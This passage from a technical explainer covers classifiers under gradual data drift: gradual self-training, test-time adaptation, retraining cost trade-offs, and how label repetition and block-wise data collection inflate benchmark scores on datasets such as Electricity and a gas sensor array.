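The ageing gas sensor shows why this can work. The cut-off from batch 1 is 50, and it still classifies every reading in batch 2 correctly. The predicted labels are therefore all correct, and they give a new cut-off of 54, which classifies all of batch 3 correctly, and so on. The classifier scores 100% on every batch, like the rolling classifier, but without any labels after batch 1. Going directly from batch 1 to batch 6 would fail, because the old cut-off puts every batch 6 reading in the acetone class.

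Now let the readings rise by 8 units a month instead of 4. The cut-off at 50 is 7 units from the nearest reading on either side, so some ethanol readings now cross it in the first month. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-source | 92 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradual self-training | 92 | 79 | 64 | 50 |
| Rolling, with true labels | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

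In batch 2, the self-trained classifier labels the highest ethanol readings as acetone. This lowers the average of the supposed acetone readings, so the next cut-off is 56.5 instead of 58. The classifier then mislabels more of the ethanol in batch 3, which puts the following cut-off even further below where it should be. By batch 5, self-training does no better than the original classifier. The rolling classifier makes the same mistakes in batch 2, but it is retrained on the true labels before batch 3, so those mistakes don't affect its next cut-off.

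### How far the errors can grow

Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on this growth for linear classifiers. They measure errors by a loss that is 0 for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a certain margin, and rises to 1 for an example on the wrong side. Let r be the distance that points may move in one step, as a fraction of the margin. The theorem requires r to be below 1 and the class frequencies to stay the same. Each step then satisfies

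new loss ≤ 2/(1 − r) × old loss + lowest possible loss + sampling error

The multiplier is at least 2, no matter how slow the drift is. If points move by half the margin, it is 4, and over five steps the bound multiplies the starting loss by 4⁶ = 4,096. The bound is then useful only if the starting loss is below about 0.02%.

Kumar and colleagues also construct a sequence of batches on which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps. In that example, a starting loss of 1% grows to at least 32% after 12 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Without drift, the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of steps. If the classifier starts with zero loss, has unlimited data and can always separate the classes by the margin, its loss stays at zero, as it does for the slowly ageing sensor.

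The result is better when each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud. If the first classifier is close to the best one, the clouds move slowly enough, and there is unlimited unlabelled data, an idealised version of self-training finds the best classifier at every step.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later replaced the exponential growth with linear growth, under different assumptions. Ignoring constants and a smaller term, its bound is the starting error plus, for each step, the average size of the shift and a sampling error of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in a batch. Dividing the same total drift into more steps makes each shift smaller, but every extra step adds another sampling error, so more intermediate batches are not always better.

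### Results without new labels

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three alternatives. The first used the source classifier unchanged, the second adapted it directly to the target, and the third pooled all the unlabelled data and ignored their order. These are the accuracies on the target, in per cent:

| Data | Source classifier, unchanged | Self-training on target only | Self-training on pooled data | Gradual self-training |
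|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial normal distributions | 47.7 | 49.6 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Handwritten digits, rotated by up to 60 degrees | 31.9 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 87.9 |
| School portraits | 75.3 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the batches matters most for the rotated digits. Each batch contains different digits, rotated only slightly further than those in the batch before, so most of the predicted labels are right. Pooling the batches, by contrast, mixes slight rotations with large ones. For the portraits, the source photographs are from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973. The source classifier got about 98% on held-out portraits from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered a bit more than a third of the drop in accuracy. No classifier was trained on true labels from just before 1969, so we can't tell how close self-training came to the score that rolling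 retraining would have reached.

The method also needs a learning rule that changes the classifier. In the sensor example, a cut-off of 50 fits the labels of batch 2 perfectly because it produced them, so a rule that accepted any cut-off with no errors could leave it at 50 forever. The halfway rule forces the cut-off to move. In neural networks, regularisation, which discourages overly complex or extreme solutions, has a similar effect. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the portraits fell from 82.6% to 76.5% without regularisation.

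Some methods update after every example instead of waiting for a batch. Dong and colleagues developed one for gas sensors. It assigns its own labels, so a small device doesn't have to store old readings. They report better accuracy than their baselines, but warn that adaptive classifiers can accumulate errors when drift is severe or long. *Classification of Evolving Data Streams with Infinitely Delayed Labels* instead represents the data by many small clusters and moves them as new examples arrive.

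### Adapting to the batch being classified

*Test-time adaptation* changes a trained model using the unlabelled inputs that it must classify. Most methods were designed for artificially damaged images. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick study gradual change instead (*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, 2024). Their method leaves most of a neural network unchanged and tracks one typical point for each class in the network's last layer. When a batch arrives, the method estimates how far each point has moved and classifies the batch with the updated points. They report consistent gains on real data that change over time, particularly with small batches and shifting class frequencies.

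The labels in this set-up all come from the source, as in the fixed-source protocol, but the inputs are newer than those in the rolling protocol. A laboratory has to collect a batch before classifying it, as with the adapting methods in the gas studies.

The results are less encouraging when labels are late but do keep arriving. Csaba and colleagues gave all methods the same amount of computing, and test-time adaptation did worse than training only on the late labels on three of their four datasets. It was about 12 points worse on satellite images with a delay of ten steps, and slightly better on the portraits. Training on predicted labels also lowered accuracy on two datasets and made little difference on the others. One reason is that it takes twice as much computing per step, so training only on the late labels allowed twice as many updates.

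Csaba and colleagues got better results by training on stored, labelled images that resemble the latest unlabelled ones. On photographs of landmarks, this recovered the entire loss from a delay of ten steps and 87% of the loss from a delay of 100 steps. On the portraits it recovered almost nothing, perhaps because the older portraits contained few examples of the new fashions.

Changing a deployed model can also make it worse, and labels are needed to tell whether it has. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) treats this as a problem of how to use a limited number of labels. A single true label can be used to evaluate several candidate models on the same input. Under drift, however, old labels become poor evidence about which model is best now, and new ones have to replace them.

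### What a fair comparison holds equal

The usual comparison gives the rolling protocol far more labelled training examples than the fixed-source protocol, nine times as many if there are ten batches of equal size. This is fair if labels are free, but when they are expensive, it is also useful to compare the protocols using the same number of labels.

Suppose a laboratory can label only 90 examples per class. It can label them all in batch 1, or ten in each of batches 1 to 9. In the moving-threshold model with a drift of 0.2 per batch, retraining is still much better, with an average accuracy of about 83% against 73%. With a drift of 0.02, the single large batch is slightly better, at 83.9% against 83.5%, because the drift reduces accuracy less than the sampling error of small batches does.

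The labels must also arrive at the same time for every method. A comparison between training on late labels and self-training is misleading if one method's labels arrive after three months and another gets some from the target batch immediately. It would be best to list with every score how many labels the method used and when they arrived.

That list should also include the labels used to choose a method's settings, since they may come from the test batches, as they did in one of the gas studies. Csaba and colleagues chose settings on the first 10% of each stream, which is closer to what a user could do. The fixed-source classifier should be tuned as much as its competitors, on data available when it was trained.

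### When retraining is worth its cost

Accuracy alone always favours retraining if it gains even a hundredth of a point. To decide whether that is worth paying for, we can express the cost of one retraining as a number of errors. Retraining then pays if

gain in accuracy × number of predictions before the next retraining > cost of retraining

In the moving-threshold model with a drift of 0.2, suppose that each batch contains 1,000 examples and that labels arrive on time. If each retraining counts as 5 errors, it is best to retrain for every batch. If it counts as 50 errors, every second batch is best, and if it counts as 200, every fourth. As this penalty rose, the laboratory would retrain less often than the rolling protocol does, even with the same data and drift.

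Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, compared six policies on 13 streams where labels arrived 800 examples late. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each retraining. When the penalty equalled one error, regular retraining had an average rank of 1.8 (1 is best) and never retraining had 4.5. At a penalty of 200 errors, regular retraining lost this large advantage, and the ranks of 4.0 and 3.5 were too close to show which policy was better.

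The benefit of retraining depended on the stream. On one set of insect recordings, a classifier that never retrained got about 17% right, while regular retraining raised this to 54%. On a stream of poker hands with very little drift, 379 rounds of retraining produced no additional correct predictions.

Rahman and Tabassum also assign a cost of 5 units to retraining a loan model and 1 unit to recalibrating it. Yearly retraining costs 45 units over nine years, and they report that their selective policy cut retraining-related cost by about 73%. But these units have no fixed relation to the losses from bad loans. A lender would have to estimate how much money a better ranking of borrowers saves before choosing between the policies.

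A new model may also need a trial before it replaces the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues first gave each new model a small share of the examples and kept it only if it did well enough. When each retraining counted as one error, removing this trial improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because most of the new models were good and the trial delayed their full use. A hospital might still insist on a trial, since one bad model could do serious harm. It would then use the old classifier for longer than the rolling protocol assumes, even if the labels arrived on time.

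## When high rolling accuracy comes from repeated labels

When labels arrive promptly, a classifier can score well without using its inputs. Suppose a factory's gas sensor takes a reading every minute, and each release of ethanol or acetone lasts several minutes. The two gases are equally common, and each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.85. Even if the sensor breaks and its readings mean nothing, a program that always predicts the last label it received, known as a no-change classifier, will be right 85% of the time. If the gases came in random order, it would be right 50% of the time.

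Ordinary learning methods can gain the same advantage by accident, without being good at telling the gases apart. Inputs often change slowly too, so the past reading most similar to a new one is often the reading from a minute ago. A method that looks for similar past cases will then copy that reading's label. A method that gives extra weight to the latest examples will lean towards whichever class came last.

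### The Electricity benchmark

The best-known example is the Electricity dataset, which contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the last 24 hours. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 concept drift experiments that had used the dataset. The label is "down" 58% of the time. If the labels were independent, the no-change classifier would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It scores 85.3% because the same label tends to repeat for many records in a row.

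Žliobaitė also showed how this can mislead researchers who test drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when the data seem to have changed. Her example is a classifier that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts at random. If it never restarts, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. Restarting after every example turns it into the no-change classifier, which scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as restarts become more frequent, even though the restarts are unrelated to drift. A detector that raises many false alarms can therefore appear to work well on these data.

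Only two of the 11 learning methods that Žliobaitė ran beat the no-change classifier's accuracy of 85.3%, with 88.6% and 86.7%. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) lists the published accuracies of 16 new methods on the same dataset. Six were higher than 85.3%, and the highest came from a test on only part of the data.

Researchers still publish Electricity results without this baseline. *AIBL* (2026), which proposes a classifier based on stored past cases, compares four methods on the last 35,312 records, with accuracies from 79.7% to 87.7%. If the no-change classifier scored about the same on those records as on the whole series, it would beat two of the four methods and come within 2.4 points of the best. The best method gives more weight to recently stored or updated cases, so repeated labels may account for some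 of its accuracy.

### When repeating the last label works

With two classes, the no-change classifier beats the strategy of always predicting the more common class if the rarer class follows itself more than half the time. To see why, let q be the share of the rarer class and r the probability that an example of it is followed by another. The no-change classifier makes one mistake when a run of the rarer class begins and another when it ends, so

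no-change error = 2q(1 − r)

Always predicting the more common class has an error of q. The first error is smaller when r is above ½. Bifet and colleagues give the same condition and the following figures, in per cent:

| Dataset | Always the more common class | Chance that the rarer class repeats | No-change classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 58 | 83 | 85 |
| Flight delays | 55 | 53 | 58 |
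| High ozone levels | 97 | 11 | 94 |

On KDD99, a dataset of computer network intrusions with more than 20 classes, the no-change classifier scores 99% because attacks come in long runs. On the ozone data, high levels are more likely than usual after other high levels, but they are so rare that never predicting them is still better.

### Kappa-temporal

Researchers who work with data streams often report Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. It compares a classifier's accuracy, p, with that of random guesses made in the same class proportions as the classifier's own predictions:

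kappa = (p − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

A kappa of 0 means accuracy is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa corrects for unequal class frequencies but not for repeated labels. On Electricity, the no-change classifier has a kappa of (0.853 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513) = 0.70, which looks respectable.

Bifet and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, with the no-change classifier in place of chance:

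kappa-temporal = (p − no-change accuracy) ÷ (1 − no-change accuracy)

They call the measure Kappa Plus. MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* also calls it Kappa Temp, and says that MOA, a program for experiments on data streams, now includes both the measure and the no-change classifier. The best method that Žliobaitė ran on Electricity had an accuracy of 88.6% and a kappa-temporal of 0.22. A naive Bayes classifier had an accuracy of 74.2% and a kappa-temporal of −0.76. On a dataset of forest types, all four learning methods that Bifet and colleagues tried had negative scores.

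Kappa-temporal can be misleading too. On the ozone data, a program that never predicts high ozone has a kappa-temporal of (0.97 − 0.94) ÷ (1 − 0.94) = 0.5, although it ignores the inputs and the past labels. Its ordinary kappa is 0. A good classifier should score well on both measures, as Bifet and colleagues recommend.

They also gave several learning methods the previous label as an extra input, so that the methods could use the repetition directly. This raised kappa-temporal above zero on both Electricity and the forest data. But this approach works best if the previous label always arrives before the next prediction, which is often unrealistic.

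### A classifier that never sees the photographs

The same problem affects neural networks trained on large streams of images. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that predicts the most common label among the last few examples without using the images. On 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, it got 50% right by repeating the last label, whereas random guessing would get about 0.01%. On 39 million photographs labeled by where they were taken, it got 17% right using the last ten labels, compared with 2% for random guessing.

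They then built a network to exploit this by taking a pretrained network and updating only its last layer, always on the newest images. On the landmarks, it got 82% of the next images right, over 30 points more than the best earlier method they tested. But at the end of the stream, it recognised only 5% of held-out images from the whole period. A network trained on a random sample of all past images got 34% of the next images right and 42% of the held-out ones.

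Their remedy is to leave a gap between the latest training image and the test image. They use the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than guessing, to add as little drift as possible. They call accuracy measured this way near-future accuracy. The gap was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for the locations. With the gap, the accuracy of networks trained only on the newest landmark images fell by about 70 points, while the accuracy of those trained on random samples hardly changed, so the ranking reversed. Drift within the gap can't explain such a large fall, because it would have affected both groups.

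A user could sometimes benefit from these correlations, although Hammoud and colleagues call them spurious. If a tourist uploads ten photographs of the Eiffel Tower and labels each one before uploading the next, each label is good evidence about the next photograph. The survey *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) suggests building such dependence into the model. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) treats a lack of temporal dependence as a defect of existing benchmarks. It builds new ones from sources such as weather and air-quality records, and some of their labels depend on how a measurement has changed since the previous record.

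Repetition and drift may also be impossible to separate completely. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues for treating them together. For example, if a factory switches to ethanol on an unknown date, a series of ethanol labels is evidence that the switch has happened, so past labels help predict future ones even if nothing else connects them.

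Whether a user gets this advantage depends on when the labels arrive. A gap of 256 images has the same effect as a label delay of 256 images. If the tourist labels the photographs only after uploading them all, near-future accuracy better predicts how the classifier will perform.

### What retraining once per batch removes

In prequential evaluation, the classifier can learn from each label before it predicts the next one. The rolling protocol removes most of this advantage if the batches are long enough. In the factory example, two labels that are k readings apart agree with probability

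½(1 + 0.7^k), where 0.7 = 2 × 0.85 − 1

This is 85% for neighbouring readings, 58% for readings five apart and 51% for readings ten apart. If the no-change classifier had to use the last label of one batch for every prediction in the next, its average accuracy would be 61% with batches of ten readings, 52% with batches of 50 and barely above 50% with batches of 1,000.

*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* shows how much the updating interval can matter on real data. It tested a decision tree with a drift detector, first updating it after every example and then only after every 50. Kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on Electricity, from 0.42 to 0.07 on the forest data and from 0.63 to 0.19 on a stream of outdoor objects. These were the three streams where such trees had noticeably outperformed trees retrained every 50 examples, and the no-change classifier also did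 very well on them. Some of the fall may come from slower adaptation to drift. On 19 of the study's 24 streams, however, the no-change classifier had a kappa below 0.2, so the problem is minor on most benchmarks, though serious on some.

Runs of the same label can even lower a rolling score. The study includes a decision tree trained on 50 examples and tested on the next 50, which is the rolling protocol with very small batches. On the outdoor objects, which come in 40 kinds, its kappa was 0.05, against 0.88 for the no-change classifier. If each kind appears in a run of about ten images, 50 examples cover only about five kinds, and most of the next 50 images show kinds that were not in the training examples. The same thing happened on a larger scale when the gas data had a batch without toluene.

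The required batch length varies by dataset. For the location photographs, which needed the longer gap, retraining on each successive group of 128 would still leave much of the dependence.

### Class frequencies and near-copies

Even with long batches, the previous batch can reveal which classes are common now. Suppose ethanol makes up 80% of the samples in batches 1 to 6 and 20% in batches 7 to 12. A program that always predicts the most common gas in its training batch would score as follows:

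| Protocol | Batches 2–6 | Batch 7 | Batches 8–12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-source | 80% | 20% | 20% | 47.3% |
| Rolling | 80% | 20% | 80% | 74.5% |

The program used no sensor readings, so the 27-point gap doesn't show that retraining helped the classifier keep up with changes in the sensor. Knowing the current class frequencies is still useful to a real factory.

Near-copies can also cross a batch boundary. If a gas release begins just before midnight on the last day of the month and the sensor records it every second, hundreds of almost identical readings may fall on each side of the boundary. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 examples in every batch are near-copies of examples in the previous batch. A classifier that gets all the copies right and 80% of the rest would score 82%. With ten batches, this would raise the rolling average by 2 points. The fixed-source average would rise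 by about 0.2 points, because only batch 2 contains copies from batch 1.

Same-period accuracy is even more vulnerable. If a laboratory picks held-out examples at random within a batch, most of them will have close neighbours in the training data. A[t,t] will then be too high, and the loss from using an older classifier will look larger than it is. Holding out whole gas releases would avoid this.

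The fixed-source protocol is less exposed to this problem because its classifier receives no labels after batch 1. But the problem remains if the inputs contain recent labels. A classifier that has learned to copy the previous label from an input column can keep doing so in every later batch, and in the factory example it would score 85% at any lag. The problem also remains if the laboratory's collection routine reveals the label in every batch. Suppose technicians clean a sensor on the first of each month, measure ethanol for two weeks and then measure acetone while the readings slowly rise. A classifier could learn that a slightly dirty sensor means acetone. This false clue will work in both protocols, however old the classifier is, as long as the routine stays the same.

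### Gases measured in blocks

Something similar happened in a popular gas dataset from 2013. The researchers recorded ten gases over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. This dataset is separate from the 36-month one on which several groups ran both protocols. Each of the 18,000 recordings lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset* (2021), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues extracted the recording times from the file names and found that the original researchers had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, although the original description could be read to mean that the order was random.

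The sensors drifted between blocks, so the block, and therefore the gas, could be identified from their readings in clean air. Dennler and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a random 80% of the recordings from one sensor board and tested it on the rest. Using only the first tenth of a second of each recording, long before any gas was released, it identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

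A common way to correct for drift is to subtract each sensor's initial reading. This reduced accuracy to chance at the start of the recording, but five seconds later, still before the release, accuracy was clearly above chance. The sensors also drifted during each recording, and this drift differed from block to block.

To find a fairer test, Dennler and colleagues chose three gases measured close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most and used a less affected board. After they subtracted the initial reading, accuracy stayed only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing until the gas was released, then rose to just over 60%. Accuracy on all ten gases had been close to 100%, although ten gases should be harder to tell apart than three. The less affected board probably received less gas, which may explain part of the difference. They still conclude that previous studies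 very likely overestimated accuracy, and list 17 publications that may be affected.

Splitting such data by time does not solve the problem. If the boundary falls between two blocks, the test data may contain a gas that the training data lack, and the classifier will fail for a reason unrelated to drift. If the boundary falls inside a block, the sensors' clean-air readings are similar on both sides, so the classifier can still identify the gas from them. A random split puts part of every block in both sets, so the classifier can do this for every block. None of these splits would measure how well the classifier recognises gases on another day.

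### Baselines and checks

Some streams deserve more suspicion than others. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) considers temporal dependence strongest where each observation develops from the previous ones, as prices do. It is likely to be weaker where chance affects the order, as when insects fly into a trap. Several checks can show whether repetition or the order of collection has inflated a score:

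- Run a baseline that ignores the inputs on the same test examples. For one-at-a-time predictions, this is the no-change classifier, using only labels that would have arrived in time. For the rolling protocol, it is the most common class in the previous batch, and for the fixed-source protocol, the most common class in batch 1.
- If the data have a cycle, also try the label from one cycle earlier. In the Electricity data, the correlation between labels peaks every 48 records, which is 24 hours.
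- Leave a gap between the training and test data, then widen it. A sharp fall at short gaps that soon levels off suggests repetition or near-copies, while steady drift usually causes a slower decline that continues as the gap grows.
- Train a classifier on something that should not reveal the label, such as the recording time or the readings before the gas is released. If it does much better than the simple baselines, the order of collection is probably giving away the answer.
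- Search for near-copies across batch boundaries, and keep all the readings from one gas release, or all the photographs from one upload, on the same side.

Laboratories can prevent much of this problem when they collect new data. Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the other gases in random order. If random order is impractical, they suggest recording several blocks under the same conditions, so that researchers can train on some blocks and test on others recorded at a different time.
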